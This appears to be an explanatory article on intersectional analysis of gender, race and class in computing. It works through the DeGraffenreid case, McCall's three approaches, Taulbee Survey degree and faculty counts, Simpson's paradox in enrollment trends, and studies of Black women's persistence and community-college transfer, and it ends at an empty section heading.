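# Gender, race and social class in computing and AI: what intersectional analyses find, and why they are scarcer than single-axis studies

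## What does an intersectional analysis see that a single-axis study misses?

Most research on inequality in computing compares women with men, or one racial group with another. These single-axis studies sort people by one attribute at a time. An intersectional analysis sorts them by two or more attributes at once to examine how the attributes act in combination. For example, it compares Black women with white women, Black men and white men, and sometimes divides those groups further by social class. The word "intersectionality" comes from *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), an article about discrimination lawsuits by the American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Sociologists, education researchers and computing organizations have since adopted it.

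### The arithmetic

Take a company that receives 1,000 job applications. The figures are invented.

| | White | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 150 hired of 500 (30%) | 39 of 150 (26%) | 189 of 650 (29%) |
| Women | 84 of 300 (28%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 89 of 350 (25%) |
| All | 234 of 800 (29%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 278 of 1,000 (28%) |

The company hired only 10% of the Black women who applied, a third of its rate for white men. An audit by gender alone or race alone would show only moderate gaps. The company hired 25% of the women and 29% of the men, and 22% of Black applicants and 29% of white applicants.

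The 25% for all women is a single-axis average, the figure for everyone who shares one attribute, whatever their race or class. Black women are a combined group: people who share two or more attributes. A single-axis average is a weighted mean of the combined groups inside it, and the weights are head counts:

(300 × 28% + 50 × 10%) ÷ 350 ≈ 25.4%

White women make up six out of every seven women here, so their hiring rate largely determines the overall rate for women. If the company had hired Black women at the same rate as white women, it would have hired 14 of them instead of 5, and the overall rate for women would have risen by less than three percentage points.

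How far Black women fall below expectation depends on how that expectation is calculated. The simplest method is additive, which starts with the baseline group's rate and adds the gap for each attribute. White men are the baseline here, at 30%. White women are 2 points below them and Black men 4 points below, so the additive expectation for Black women is 30 − 2 − 4 = 24%. Their actual rate is 10%, and the 14-point difference is the interaction. Comparing the gender gaps gives the same result, because the gap between men and women is 2 points among white applicants and 16 among Black applicants, and 16 − 2 = 14.

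The size of an interaction, and even its direction, depends on whether a researcher adds or multiplies the effects of gender and race. Suppose a benefits office wrongly rejects 1% of claims from white men, 4% from white women, 5% from Black men and 12% from Black women. Adding the gaps gives an expected rate of 1 + 3 + 4 = 8% for Black women, so their actual rate is 4 percentage points higher than expected. But white women's rate is four times that of white men and Black men's is five times, so multiplying gives an expected rate of 1% × 4 × 5 = 20%, and the actual 12% is lower than expected. Both calculations are valid, so a researcher who reports an interaction has to state whether the scale is additive or multiplicative.

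The combined figure is informative even when the interaction is zero. If the company had hired Black women at exactly the additive expectation of 24%, they would still have had the lowest rate of the four groups, and neither single-axis average would have shown it.

### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

The first case in Crenshaw's article concerned a General Motors car plant in St. Louis. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the company employed only one Black woman there before 1970, as a janitor. Until May 1970, it kept women off the assembly line except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production, citing state rules that limited women's working hours and kept them away from moving machinery. It employed some women in the cushion room, where workers made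 seats and upholstery, but no Black women.

General Motors then hired 6 Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973 it had 155 among roughly 8,500 employees, or under 2%, while population statistics cited by the appeals judges put Black women at nearly 22% of metropolitan St. Louis. In January 1974, during a recession, the company cut the plant from 8,561 workers to 6,378, a loss of about a quarter. Its agreement with the United Automobile Workers required it to lay off the most recent hires first, so the layoffs fell on people hired after May 24, 1968. Every Black woman in production lost her job, and the only Black woman who stayed was the janitor.

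Five of these women sued the company and the union under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids employment discrimination. They challenged the seniority rule. As written, it treated everyone alike, but seniority ran from the date of hire, and the company's past practice had kept Black women from being hired early. Emma DeGraffenreid started work in June 1973 and lost her job seven months later. She said she would have applied in 1965 if the company had not discriminated, and a worker hired then would have kept her job. The women asked to sue on behalf of Black women specifically.

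In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Harris Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri at first declined to decide the case without a trial, then reconsidered on his own initiative and ruled against the plaintiffs. He found no sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, partly because General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act took effect, though those women were white. He thought the race claim was viable but wanted to join it to another race case against the company. When the judge in that case refused, Wangelin dismissed the claim too, leaving the women free to bring it again. He would not consider race and sex together. In passages that Crenshaw quotes, he wrote that a combined claim would be a "super-remedy" that the drafters of the law had not intended. He also feared that new protected classes,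 limited only by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", would open Pandora's box.

The plaintiffs had named one group and could show what had happened to it, so the judge's worry about numbers had little to do with their case, although combined groups do multiply quickly. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit wrote that it did "not subscribe entirely" to his reasoning. But after two new Supreme Court opinions, it upheld part of the outcome on other grounds and sent the rest back to the lower court.

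### What Crenshaw drew from it

Crenshaw called the judge's reasoning a "single-axis framework". She argued that it defined sex discrimination by white women's experience and race discrimination by Black men's, so the law protected Black women only as far as their experience matched one or the other. In terms of the hiring table, the judge looked at the totals for women and for Black people but left out Black women. Crenshaw noted that a white man who sues for reverse discrimination also combines race and sex, since he cannot show race discrimination if white women are unharmed, or sex discrimination if Black men are unharmed. Yet she knew of no case in which a court had rejected such a claim for that reason.

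She acknowledges in a footnote that the ruling did not bind every court. Other judges, as in *Jefferies* in 1980, had held that Title VII does protect Black women, but she objected that even they regarded such claims as a departure from the standard kind.

In two further cases, judges treated Black women as too different from white women or Black men, rather than too similar to them. At Hughes Helicopters in the late 1970s, white men held 70% to 77% of first-level supervisory posts, Black men 9% to 11%, white women 2% to 3%, and Black women at most about 2%. The plaintiff, a Black woman named Moore, wanted to represent all women. The court refused because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman and might not speak for white women. That left her with statistics on Black women alone, a group so small that promoting just two would have brought it up to its expected share. The court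 would not find discrimination on such figures. In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women sued a pharmaceutical plant on behalf of all its Black employees. The court found extensive race discrimination but would not let them represent Black men, and it awarded back pay only to the Black women.

Crenshaw conceded that her criticisms might look inconsistent. In one case Black women lost because a judge would not see them as distinct from white women, and in the others because judges thought them too distinct to represent anyone else. She answered with the comparison that gave the concept its name. A person standing at a crossroads can be hit by a car from any direction, or by cars from all directions at once. Black women, she wrote, sometimes meet discrimination much as white women do, sometimes much as Black men do, and often both kinds together. Sometimes they also meet discrimination as Black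 women, in a form that is not the sum of the other two.

Only that last possibility requires a statistical interaction. The "double-discrimination" she also describes could produce gaps that simply add up. Elsewhere in the article she makes a stronger claim, that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". This may be false for any particular hiring rate or salary, so it is better treated as a reason to look for an interaction than as a prediction that there will be one.

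### Earlier statements of the idea

Black feminists had made much the same argument more than a decade earlier, and had included class. The Combahee River Collective, a group that had been meeting since 1974, declared in April 1977 that "the major systems of oppression are interlocking". Its members found it hard to separate race, class and sex because they mostly experienced them at the same time. They gave the example of white men raping Black women as a means of political repression, which they considered neither purely racial nor purely sexual oppression. They were socialists who agreed with much of Marx's analysis, but thought it had to go further to explain the economic position of Black women, who were not "merely raceless, sexless workers".

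In science the corresponding text is *The Double Bind: The Price of Being a Minority Woman in Science*, which Shirley Malcom, Paula Quick Hall and Janet Welsh Brown published with the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1976, the year of the district court's ruling. It reported on a conference where minority women in science had shared their experiences. The National Academies' *Seeking Solutions* (2013), which summarizes a later conference on women of color in academia, calls it a touchstone for researchers who wanted to study such experiences rigorously. *Seeking Solutions* also notes a need for better data by race, sex and field, which published totals for "women" and "minorities" do not provide.

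### Three ways of doing the research

By the early 2000s many scholars accepted that race, gender and class should be studied together, but few had said how. McCall's *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (2005) sorted the existing work into three approaches by how much researchers trusted the categories themselves.

The *anticategorical* approach rejects fixed categories. Its followers regard divisions such as man and woman, or Black and white, as simplifications that help create the inequalities they describe. They question what separates a man from a woman and find many genders rather than two, and they find that mixed ancestry similarly blurs the lines between races. This is a serious objection to any table like the one above, which can only count people in predefined categories.

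Researchers who take the *intracategorical* approach keep the categories but treat them warily, and study one neglected combined group in depth through personal narratives, interviews or fieldwork. McCall credits this approach with starting the field. It can show that a group is less disadvantaged in one respect and more in another. One early argument was that slavery forced Black women to work on a par with Black men, which left them more equal to Black men than white women were to white men. Black women were also more exposed to sexual violence, because white people did not think them worth protecting as women. A single score for disadvantage would hide that contrast. The approach's limitation is that other groups appear mainly as background.

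The *intercategorical* approach, which McCall used herself, provisionally adopts existing categories and compares all the groups they create. This soon becomes unwieldy, because crossing two genders with three social classes makes six groups, and adding only two races makes twelve. Researchers usually need a model with interaction effects, which can estimate, for example, how much the effect of race on income differs between men and women. An additive model assumes that it does not differ. The approach treats the existence of complex differences as a hypothesis, so finding that the broad groups describe the situation well enough is a legitimate result.

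McCall's own study of wages in American cities in 1989 shows what an intersectional analysis can find when it includes class, which she measured by college education. Relative to the urban average, the overall wage gap between men and women was high in Detroit, an industrial city, and low in Dallas, a postindustrial one. Among college-educated workers, the gap was instead low in Detroit and high in Dallas. A comparison of the two cities by gender alone would have been right only about women without degrees. Averages can therefore mislead about sizeable groups as well as small ones. She concluded that policies aimed at gender, such as comparable worth, suited places like Detroit better, while campaigns for a higher minimum wage might do more in postindustrial cities.

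Most quantitative studies of combined groups in computing are intercategorical. Interviews with Black women or Latinas about their careers are closer to intracategorical research.

### Measuring gaps and explaining them

People use the word "intersectionality" for claims of quite different strength. The philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva ask what the "intersectional thesis" is about and find remarkably diverse answers, from the nature of oppression to the value of multifactor analysis. For reading empirical studies, the most useful distinction is between two claims. The weaker claim is that researchers should measure combined groups because single-axis averages can mislead. Arithmetic is enough to establish this. The stronger claim is that overlapping systems of power produce the gaps. The Combahee River Collective clearly meant the stronger one, and the computing field's own definitions often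 include it. For example, *Intersectionality in Tech 101*, a primer from the National Center for Women & Information Technology (NCWIT), describes social systems that put barriers before some people and give "privilege and power" to others. Scholars disagree about whether a study that only compares groups counts as intersectional.

A table of rates can neither prove nor disprove the stronger claim. In the invented company, Black women might have applied mainly for the posts with the fewest openings, which could have produced the same 10% even if managers treated all applicants for each post alike. That would still leave the question of why they applied for those posts. Racism and sexism could also both be at work without any interaction, if their effects simply add up. To explain a gap, a researcher needs evidence about how decisions were made. There was a good deal of such evidence at the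 St. Louis plant: a policy that kept women off the line until 1970, a cushion room with women in it but no Black women, and a layoff rule based on date of hire.

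## How do gender and race together shape who studies and works in computing?

Recent counts by gender and race together come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The association, which represents computing departments and research laboratories in North America, invited 226 departments and schools, nearly all of them in universities that grant PhDs in computing. The 141 that replied, 133 in the US and 8 in Canada, awarded 41,858 bachelor's degrees in computer science in the academic year 2024–25.

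The counts below come from *Bachelor's Programs*, the undergraduate chapter of the Computing Research Association's survey. They cover the 33,089 graduates for whom departments reported both gender and race. Foreign students form a single group, whatever their race.

| | Women | Men | Women's share within the group | These women's share of all graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 425 | 935 | 31% | 1.3% |
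| Asian | 3,392 | 8,047 | 30% | 10.3% |
| Foreign students | 1,543 | 4,171 | 27% | 4.7% |
| More than one race | 290 | 957 | 23% | 0.9% |
| Hispanic | 677 | 2,555 | 21% | 2.0% |
| White | 1,866 | 8,093 | 19% | 5.6% |
| All, including smaller groups | 8,213 | 24,811 | 25% | 24.8% |

### Two measures of underrepresentation

The two percentages rank Black, Hispanic and white women in opposite orders. Women earned 31% of the degrees that went to Black graduates and only 19% of those that went to white graduates. Yet white women earned more than four times as many degrees as Black women. The measures are linked, because a combined group's share of all graduates is the share of its race multiplied by the share of women within that race:

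Black women: 4.1% × 31.3% ≈ 1.3%

White women: 30.2% × 18.7% ≈ 5.6%

Computer science has few Black women mainly because it has few Black graduates of either sex. The gender gap among Black graduates is wide, but it is the narrowest in the table.

Women's share of graduates within a race shows whether women earn the degree as often as men of the same race. It does not depend on how many people of that race there are, so if two Black women and two Black men graduated in a class of 400, the women's share among Black graduates would be 50%. A group's share of all graduates shows how much of the field it makes up. A typical graduating class of 100 would include one Black woman. In its commentary, the association calls women's degree numbers low in every racial group, "especially for Black/African American and Multiracial graduates". That is true of the counts, but the gender gap is not worst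 among Black graduates, although the wording could easily suggest that it is.

A fifth of the graduates are missing from the table because their departments did not report gender, race or both. The contrast between Black and white graduates would remain even with considerable error in the gender data. If all 158 Black graduates of unknown gender were men and all 636 white ones were women, women's share would still be 28% among Black graduates and 24% among white ones. The one-point difference between Black and Asian graduates, however, could easily disappear. Missing race data create more uncertainty than missing gender data, since 6,681 graduates have no race on record.

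The results also depend on which degrees a researcher counts. The same departments and schools award degrees in "information", a field related to computer science. Women made up nearly half of Asian information graduates, 41% of Black graduates, 31% of white graduates and 30% of Hispanic graduates. Black women made up 4% of all information graduates, three times their share in computer science.

### Comparison with the population

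A group's share of graduates is hard to interpret without knowing its share of the people who might have graduated. Lunn, Zahedi and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Intersectionality and Computer Science Demographics*, quote Census Bureau figures for 2018. The US population was 60.1% white and not Hispanic, 18.5% Hispanic, 13.4% Black and 5.9% Asian. Women and girls made up 50.8%. These figures cover race and gender separately, but they give rough estimates for the combined groups if we assume that the female share is the same in every racial or ethnic group. The next table compares these estimates with the survey's graduates, excluding foreign students.

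| | Share of resident graduates | Share of population (estimate) | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 29.6% | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| White women | 6.8% | 30.5% | 0.22 |
| Hispanic men | 9.3% | 9.1% | 1.0 |
| Hispanic women | 2.5% | 9.4% | 0.26 |
| Black men | 3.4% | 6.6% | 0.52 |
| Black women | 1.6% | 6.8% | 0.23 |
| Asian men | 29.4% | 2.9% | 10 |
| Asian women | 12.4% | 3.0% | 4.1 |

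By this measure, white women are about as underrepresented as Black women. Both earned a little under a quarter of the degrees expected from their share of the population, and Hispanic women did only slightly better. Race makes more difference among men. White and Hispanic men are at parity, while Black men earned half the degrees expected. White men are only at parity, in a field known for being white and male, because Asian Americans earned 42% of these degrees, which leaves a smaller share for everyone else.

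Black women do better here than gender and race would separately predict, whereas they did worse in the invented hiring figures. White women's ratio is 0.22 of white men's, and Black men's is 0.52 of it, so multiplying the two predicts 0.12 for Black women, about half the actual 0.23. Adding the gaps gives an impossible negative ratio (1 − 0.78 − 0.48 = −0.26). The gender gap is proportionally smaller among Black graduates than among white ones, but Black women's ratio is still less than a quarter of white men's.

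These ratios are rough because the population figures cover all ages. Young Americans are more often Hispanic and less often white than older ones, so the table probably makes white women look a little too scarce and Hispanic men a little too common.

The choice of universities matters more. Those in the survey look typical of the country on gender but not on race. Women earned 25% of the survey's computer science degrees, and NGCP's *STEM Statistics*, from a US network that promotes science and technology to girls, gives 23% for the whole country in 2023. Black students earned about 4% of the degrees with race on record in the Taulbee Survey. *Simpson's Paradox and Lagging Progress in Completion Trends of Underrepresented Students* (Taylor, Drucker and colleagues, 2023), which used federal data on all accredited institutions, found that they earned about 8% of computer science degrees in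 2019. Some of the difference may be real change since 2019, but Lunn and colleagues point out that a survey of PhD-granting departments can leave out historically Black colleges, which were founded to educate Black students and still produce many Black science graduates. Black women's national share is therefore probably above 1.3%.

Differences in college completion explain only part of the shortfall at these universities. NCES (2024), the statistics agency of the US Department of Education, reports that in 2022–23 Black students received 10.2% and Hispanic students 17.5% of all bachelor's degrees awarded to US citizens and permanent residents. The corresponding shares of computer science degrees in the Taulbee departments were lower, at about 5% and 12%.

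### Doctorates and faculty posts

White women are better represented among new computer science doctorates than among bachelor's graduates, while Black and Hispanic women are less well represented. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* lists 1,909 new doctorates in computer science, half of which went to foreign students. Three went to Black women and two to Hispanic women, compared with 76 to white women and 47 to Asian women. Measured against the population as before, white women rise from 0.22 at the bachelor's level to 0.46 at the doctoral level, while Black women fall from 0.23 to 0.08 and Hispanic women from 0.26 to 0.04. White women's figure rises partly because Asian Americans earn a smaller share of the doctorates awarded to residents than of the bachelor's degrees, which leaves a larger share for other groups. That should have raised the figures for Black and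 Hispanic women as well.

These figures are so small that a few more graduates in one year could double them, and race is unknown for 410 of the 1,909. The programs had 58 Black women and 56 Hispanic women enrolled, so more may earn doctorates in the coming years. But about 5 Black women received a doctorate that year for every 100 enrolled, compared with about 15 white women for every 100 enrolled. Black women may have started more recently or left more often, or their race may be missing from the degree records. The survey does not track individual students, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

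The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Demographics* covers 7,478 posts, from postdoctoral researchers to full professors. Black women hold 57 of them, Hispanic women 35, Asian women 483 and white women 749. Again the gender gap is narrowest where the numbers are small, since women are 43% of Black faculty and 26% of white faculty. Black people of either sex hold 2.2% of the posts with usable race data and Hispanic people 2.8%, according to the chapter's tables. (Its summary gives 1.1% for each, which the tables contradict.)

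The 1,963 full professors include 16 Black men, 5 Black women and 2 Hispanic women. Among assistant professors, the entry rank of the tenure track, there are 12 Black men and 12 Black women. The share of tenure-track professors who hold the highest rank, full professor, is 55% for white men, 42% for white women, 39% for Black men and 18% for Black women. These figures don't establish that Black women face a disadvantage beyond the gender gap and the race gap combined, because only 28 Black women are on the tenure track. If the two gaps simply added up, about seven of them would be full professors, only two more than the actual number.

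These percentages also do not measure promotion. Becoming a full professor takes many years, so a group that universities began hiring only recently will have few members at that rank, even if it is treated fairly. The counts may also be too low, because race is unknown for 1,745 of the 7,478 posts. Female full professors hold 91 of those 1,745 posts, while only seven Black and Hispanic women in total are known to hold that rank.

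### Three decades of enrollment

The groups have not always ranked as they do today. The Taulbee reports did not show undergraduates by gender and race together until the 2012–13 edition, so for a longer view Lunn and colleagues used student records from 19 US universities. These covered about 43,000 computing students between 1987 and 2018. For each year, they calculated the share of all computing students in each group defined by gender and race.

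White women fell from 19.7% of the students in 1987 to 7.6% in 2018. Black women rose from 6.6% in 1987 to 14.3% in 1991, when they outnumbered every other group of women and Black men (11.1%). Their share then fell below 5% by 2000 and to 0.7% by 2018. Asian women rose from 0.7% to 4.0%. Hispanic women never exceeded 2.0%, although Hispanic men rose from 2.9% to 7.6% by 2017, and Native American women never reached 1%. A chart of all women in computing would have shown a long decline and hidden these differences between groups.

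The database's later figures for Black students are too low because two historically Black institutions stopped reporting around 2003 and 2004. Their departure cannot explain the fall from 14.3% to under 5%, which had already happened by 2000. But other universities also joined and left over the years, and with only 19 in all, a single large one could change the overall trend.

The study also reports "graduation rates" up to 2012, but these are each group's share of all computing graduates, not the proportion of its students who finished. Black women peaked at 9.3% of graduates in 1995, four years after they made up 14.3% of students. Lunn and colleagues take differences like this as a sign that women were dropping out. They may well be right, but the evidence is weak because one group's share can also fall when another group finishes more often or grows faster. White women, by contrast,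 reached 23.3% of graduates in 1990, above their highest share of enrollment in any year of the data. Following individual students from entry to degree would show whether women were dropping out.

The researchers looked for causes in events of the period. They suggest that student protests over racism in the late 1980s, and the promises universities made in response, may have drawn more Black students to college and, as a result, into computing. They call this link speculative. The protests fit the timing of the rise, but they do not explain why Black women came to outnumber Black men in computing.

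National counts confirm that Black women were once much better represented in computing. Two federal tables covering all institutions, *Bachelor's degrees awarded to women, by field, citizenship, and race/ethnicity* and *Bachelor's degrees, by field, citizenship, and race/ethnicity* (2004), together show that women earned 1,237 of the 2,398 computer science degrees awarded to Black graduates in 1994, or 52%. In 2001 they earned 1,989 of 4,291, or 46%. Black women's degrees rose by 61% over that period, but Black men's almost doubled, which opened the gender gap.

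A third table in the series, *Bachelor's degrees, by race/ethnicity, citizenship, sex, and field*, lists 43,184 computer science degrees for 2001, so Black women earned 4.6% of the total. Among graduates not counted as Black, women earned about 25% of the degrees, little more than half their share among Black graduates.

The number of women earning bachelor's degrees in computer science then fell sharply and recovered. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Bachelor's degrees awarded to women, by field, citizenship, ethnicity, and race*, women earned 9,939 of these degrees in 2006, 6,884 in 2008, and 12,222 in 2016. The number earned by Hispanic women followed the same course, from 791 to 551 to 1,219. Over the decade it grew by 54%, compared with 23% for all women. Hispanic women's share of women's degrees therefore rose, but only to a tenth.

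### When the national trend differs from most colleges

Averages over institutions can mislead, just as averages over people can. Taylor and colleagues found that the number of computer science degrees going to Black students rose from 2011 to 2019, but the number going to other students rose faster, so the Black share of graduates fell from 10% to 8%. In other fields, the Black share held steady at around 9%. Yet at most individual institutions, the Black share of computer science graduates went up.

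They call this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in separate groups weakens or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose nine small colleges each graduate 50 computer scientists a year and raise the Black share from 10% to 12%, while at one university with 1,000 graduates it falls from 10% to 7%. Nine of the ten institutions have improved, but the Black share across all ten has fallen from 10% (145 of 1,450 graduates) to 8.6% (124). The researchers found essentially this pattern in the national data, where the institutions with falling shares had the largest graduating classes. The falls were concentrated in the South, especially the Southeast, where much of the Black population lives.

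In the strict form of the paradox, the Black share of graduates rises at every institution but falls overall. For example, one university might raise its Black share from 20% to 21% with 500 graduates each year, while another goes from 4% to 5% and grows from 500 graduates to 2,000. The combined share drops from 12% to 8.2% because the growth took place at the university with the lower share. A university whose own share is falling needs to find out why, but if the overall decline comes from growth elsewhere, the remedy is to get more Black students into the programs that are expanding.

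The researchers measured these trends with a correlation coefficient, which shows how steady a trend is but not how large. It runs from −1 for a perfectly steady fall to +1 for a perfectly steady rise. Nationally, it was −0.93 for the Black share in computer science and −0.06 in other fields. The Black share in computer science fell by about two percentage points in eight years. In a small department, one or two graduates can change the coefficient substantially. The women's share rose nationally from 19% to 21%, and the average institution saw a similar change. The researchers did not analyze race and gender together, so the study does not show whether Black women or Black men account for more of the decline.

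### The workforce

Official figures on jobs show less about how gender and race combine in computing than figures on degrees do. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) reports 2023 data on workers by sex in one table and by race in another. White people held 59% of science and engineering jobs, the same as their share of all jobs, but that figure does not separate men from women or computing from other fields such as chemistry.

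NGCP puts women at 26% of computer and mathematical scientists, close to their share of computer science degrees. NGCP's *The State of Girls in STEM* (2026) comes closest to giving a figure for gender and race combined. Women are 35% of the workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but Latina, Black and Native American women together are less than 10% of it, compared with about 17% of the population by the estimates used above. This workforce is much broader than computing, and the figure merges three groups with very different histories in computing.

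Only a table that crosses gender and race can show how many women of each race work in computing, because multiplying women's share of the jobs by, say, Black workers' share can give the wrong answer. Women earned 24.8% of the Taulbee degrees and Black graduates earned 4.1%, so multiplying would predict about 338 Black women, but there were 425. The same method would predict 2,479 white women, a third more than the actual 1,866. Beldon, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *NCWIT Scorecard*, chart US computing occupations by gender and race together and let anyone download the data.

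All these figures are American except those for the eight Canadian departments. NGCP gives an estimate that 22% of people working in AI worldwide are women. This is a single-axis figure, averaged across countries and races.

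## Do women of different races have different experiences and outcomes in computing?

Researchers have used student surveys, national data on transfers between colleges, and interviews to study why some groups are small in computing and what happens to their members once they are in the field. Counts of graduates and professors do not show either. Most of these studies are about American students, and many are about Black women.

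### What goes with wanting to stay

Fisk, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *Retaining Black Women in Computing*, examined which parts of a support program were associated with an intention to stay in the field, and whether these differed among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. To their knowledge, nobody had made that comparison quantitatively before, because samples of computing students usually include too few Black women.

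The STARS Computing Corps, a program funded by the US National Science Foundation, had enough students to compare women of different races. Its students run computing projects with a faculty mentor, such as a robotics club for a middle school or tutoring for beginners. Between 2008 and 2017, 814 undergraduates at 51 institutions, 37% of those in the program, answered the relevant questions in an end-of-semester survey. About equal numbers were Black and white, and roughly a quarter attended historically Black colleges.

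The survey listed 12 things the program might have done for a student, such as increasing her confidence, and asked her to agree or disagree on a six-point scale. Four more questions asked whether it had increased her commitment to her major and to a computing career, and her interest in graduate study and in computing research. The researchers averaged these four answers into a persistence score. For each group separately, they then fitted a linear regression:

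persistence score = constant + b₁ × career awareness + b₂ × confidence + … + b₁₂ × leadership skills

Each coefficient b shows how much higher the persistence score was among students who rated that item one point higher but rated the other 11 the same. The table gives the coefficients for eight of the 12 items. An asterisk marks those that were statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing 12 items.

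| The program… | Black women (142) | Black men (166) | White women (156) | White men (152) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made me more aware of career opportunities | 0.22* | 0.12 | 0.24* | 0.22* |
| increased my collaboration with faculty | 0.18* | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| let me network professionally | 0.17 | 0.30* | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| made me more confident in my computing abilities | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25* | 0.34* |
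| let me work with people like me | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.24* | 0.14 |
| let me help others see the value of computing | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.19* | 0.12 |
| developed my computing skills and knowledge | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| was personally rewarding | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.07 | −0.15 |

Two items, career awareness and collaboration with faculty, were significant for Black women. Career awareness was also significant for white women and white men, but collaboration with faculty was significant for no other group. Confidence was significant for white women and men but not for Black women or men. Fisk and colleagues suspect that a Black woman must already be very confident to study computing at all, so a further boost makes little difference. They also suggest that career awareness matters because students often learn about computing jobs from their parents, especially fathers, and few Black women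 have a parent in the field. The survey did not test either explanation.

The paper concludes that many efforts to attract "women" to computing are designed around white women, since these efforts often emphasize confidence, working with others and social value. The coefficients suggest this, but the paper reports no test of whether they differ between groups. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is about the same size in both. For example, the coefficient for skills was significant in the whole sample (0.16) but not among Black men (0.18), because the whole sample is five times as large. Among Black women, the coefficient for faculty collaboration (0.18) was significant and the one for networking (0.17) fell just short, while "personally rewarding" had a larger coefficient than either but was not significant.

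Faculty collaboration is the item that seems to set Black women apart, but judging from its reported significance, the true coefficient for them could easily be 0.11 higher or lower. If the figure for white women is about as uncertain, the difference between the two groups is 0.15, give or take 0.16, so it could be zero. The gap on working with "people like me" is wider, at 0.26, and is more likely to be real. The researchers could have tested these gaps directly by fitting one model to all four groups, with an interaction term for each item.

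The same problem affects their claim that Black women's needs overlap more with Black men's than with white women's. No item was significant for both Black women and Black men, while career awareness was significant for both Black and white women. They base the claim on networking, where the result for Black women was only marginal, and on confidence, where neither Black women nor Black men had a significant result.

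The study also did not follow students to see who stayed. Fisk and colleagues cite other research in which intentions predicted later enrollment in computing courses, but in this study both the causes and the outcome are students' opinions of the same program. A student who enjoyed the program would probably agree with most statements about it, which may be why the 12 answers explain over three-quarters of the variation in the persistence score. The paper gives average scores only for the whole sample, so it does not show whether Black women were less inclined to stay than other students.

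### Programs that work for "women"

If white and Black women do need different things, an evaluation that averages over all women could easily miss the difference. That could have happened with two of the best-known successes in the field. Carnegie Mellon University raised women's share of its incoming computer science students from 7% in 1995 to 42% in 2000, and Harvey Mudd College raised their share of its graduates from 15% in 2006 to 55% in 2016. According to Fisk and colleagues, neither effort came with a quantitative analysis by race, probably because there were so few women who weren't white or Asian.

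Perez-Felkner, Erichsen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *Computing Education Interventions to Increase Gender Equity from 2000 to 2020*. They began with 168 publications and kept 48 that evaluated a program and met their standards for method and reporting. They were disappointed that few intersectional studies passed. Their search may have contributed, since the terms they list all pair gender or women with computing, and none mentions race.

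Of the 48 programs, 32 measured motivation, which includes confidence, interest and a sense of belonging. Motivation improved in 23 of those. Only 12 programs measured whether participants stayed in computing. The review counts a program that raises women's confidence as a success, but Fisk and colleagues found no significant link between confidence and persistence for Black women.

Some of the programs were for girls of particular races or ethnicities. COMPUGIRLS served girls of color, and Young Women in Computing in New Mexico aimed to interest Hispanic girls. Evaluations of such programs can show whether an approach works for the girls it is meant for, but they can't show whether those girls needed a different approach unless they include other groups for comparison. A general approach seems to have worked widely in at least one experiment. Researchers built a website to make computing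 more appealing to girls aged 9 to 12, and interest and enjoyment rose across demographic subgroups.

### Transfer from community colleges

Many American students start at a community college, which offers two-year degrees, and then transfer to a university to complete a bachelor's degree. Community colleges enroll many Black, Latina and Indigenous women, yet most research on women in computing has followed students who entered a university directly. Transfer students may also face stigma at the university, and Blaney, Hernandez and colleagues report evidence in *Transfer Student Receptivity in Patriarchal STEM Contexts* that this stigma is gendered in computer science.

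Blaney, Rodriguez and Stevens (2024), in *Transfer-Intending Women in Computing*, used a national survey to study community college students who planned to transfer. Their first analysis covered 28,886 computing students at 416 colleges. Women's share fell from 17.3% in 2014–16 to 14.9% in 2017–19. The decline was among white women. Women of color, a category that here includes Asian women, remained between 8% and 9% of the students throughout.

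While women of color remained a steady share of the students, men of color grew from 31.5% in 2011–13 to 39.9% in 2017–19. As a result, women fell from about 21% to about 18% of students of color. The gender gap also widened among white students, but there the reason was a decline in white women's share.

*Pathways into Computing*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a similar pattern among people who completed the transfer, using the National Survey of College Graduates for 2010 to 2023. Among computing graduates who had first earned a community college degree, the shares of Asian, Black and Hispanic people rose, while the gap between men and women persisted or grew. Black and Hispanic men could account for most of the racial gains, as men of color did in the earlier survey, but the abstract reports race and gender separately, so we can't tell from its figures.

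In their second analysis, Blaney and colleagues looked at how 9,161 of the more recent students lived and paid for college. Women were more likely than men to be married and to have children. They spent more time on nearly every activity in the survey, including caregiving, commuting and studying, but about the same time on paid work. Women relied more on loans, grants and scholarships, while men relied more on their own income, their families and military benefits.

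Some of these differences did not hold for every group of women. About 5% of all women relied heavily on military or veterans' benefits, compared with 9% of men, but nearly 20% of Indigenous women did. Black women relied on loans more than any other group of women, and white women relied on them more than Asian women and Latinas did. Asian women got the most help from their families. Latinas, who were the most likely to be first-generation students, relied more on grants and their own earnings.

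Women of color were not behind on every measure. Black women used career advising more often than white women, and Latinas and Asian women used transfer advising more often. Blaney and colleagues suggest that racism and sexism may lead these women to overprepare. A simpler explanation is that students whose families know less about universities need more advice, but that would not explain the result for Asian women, 84% of whom had college-educated parents. Indigenous women used transfer advising least, perhaps because over half of the Indigenous students attended rural colleges, which may offer less of it.

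Black women borrowed more than white women, but this gap could be due to race alone, because the racial comparisons cover only women and don't show whether it was larger than the gap between Black and white men. Students were also surveyed only once, before any of them had transferred, so the data cannot link loans or advising to who eventually got a degree.

### What Black women say about their experience

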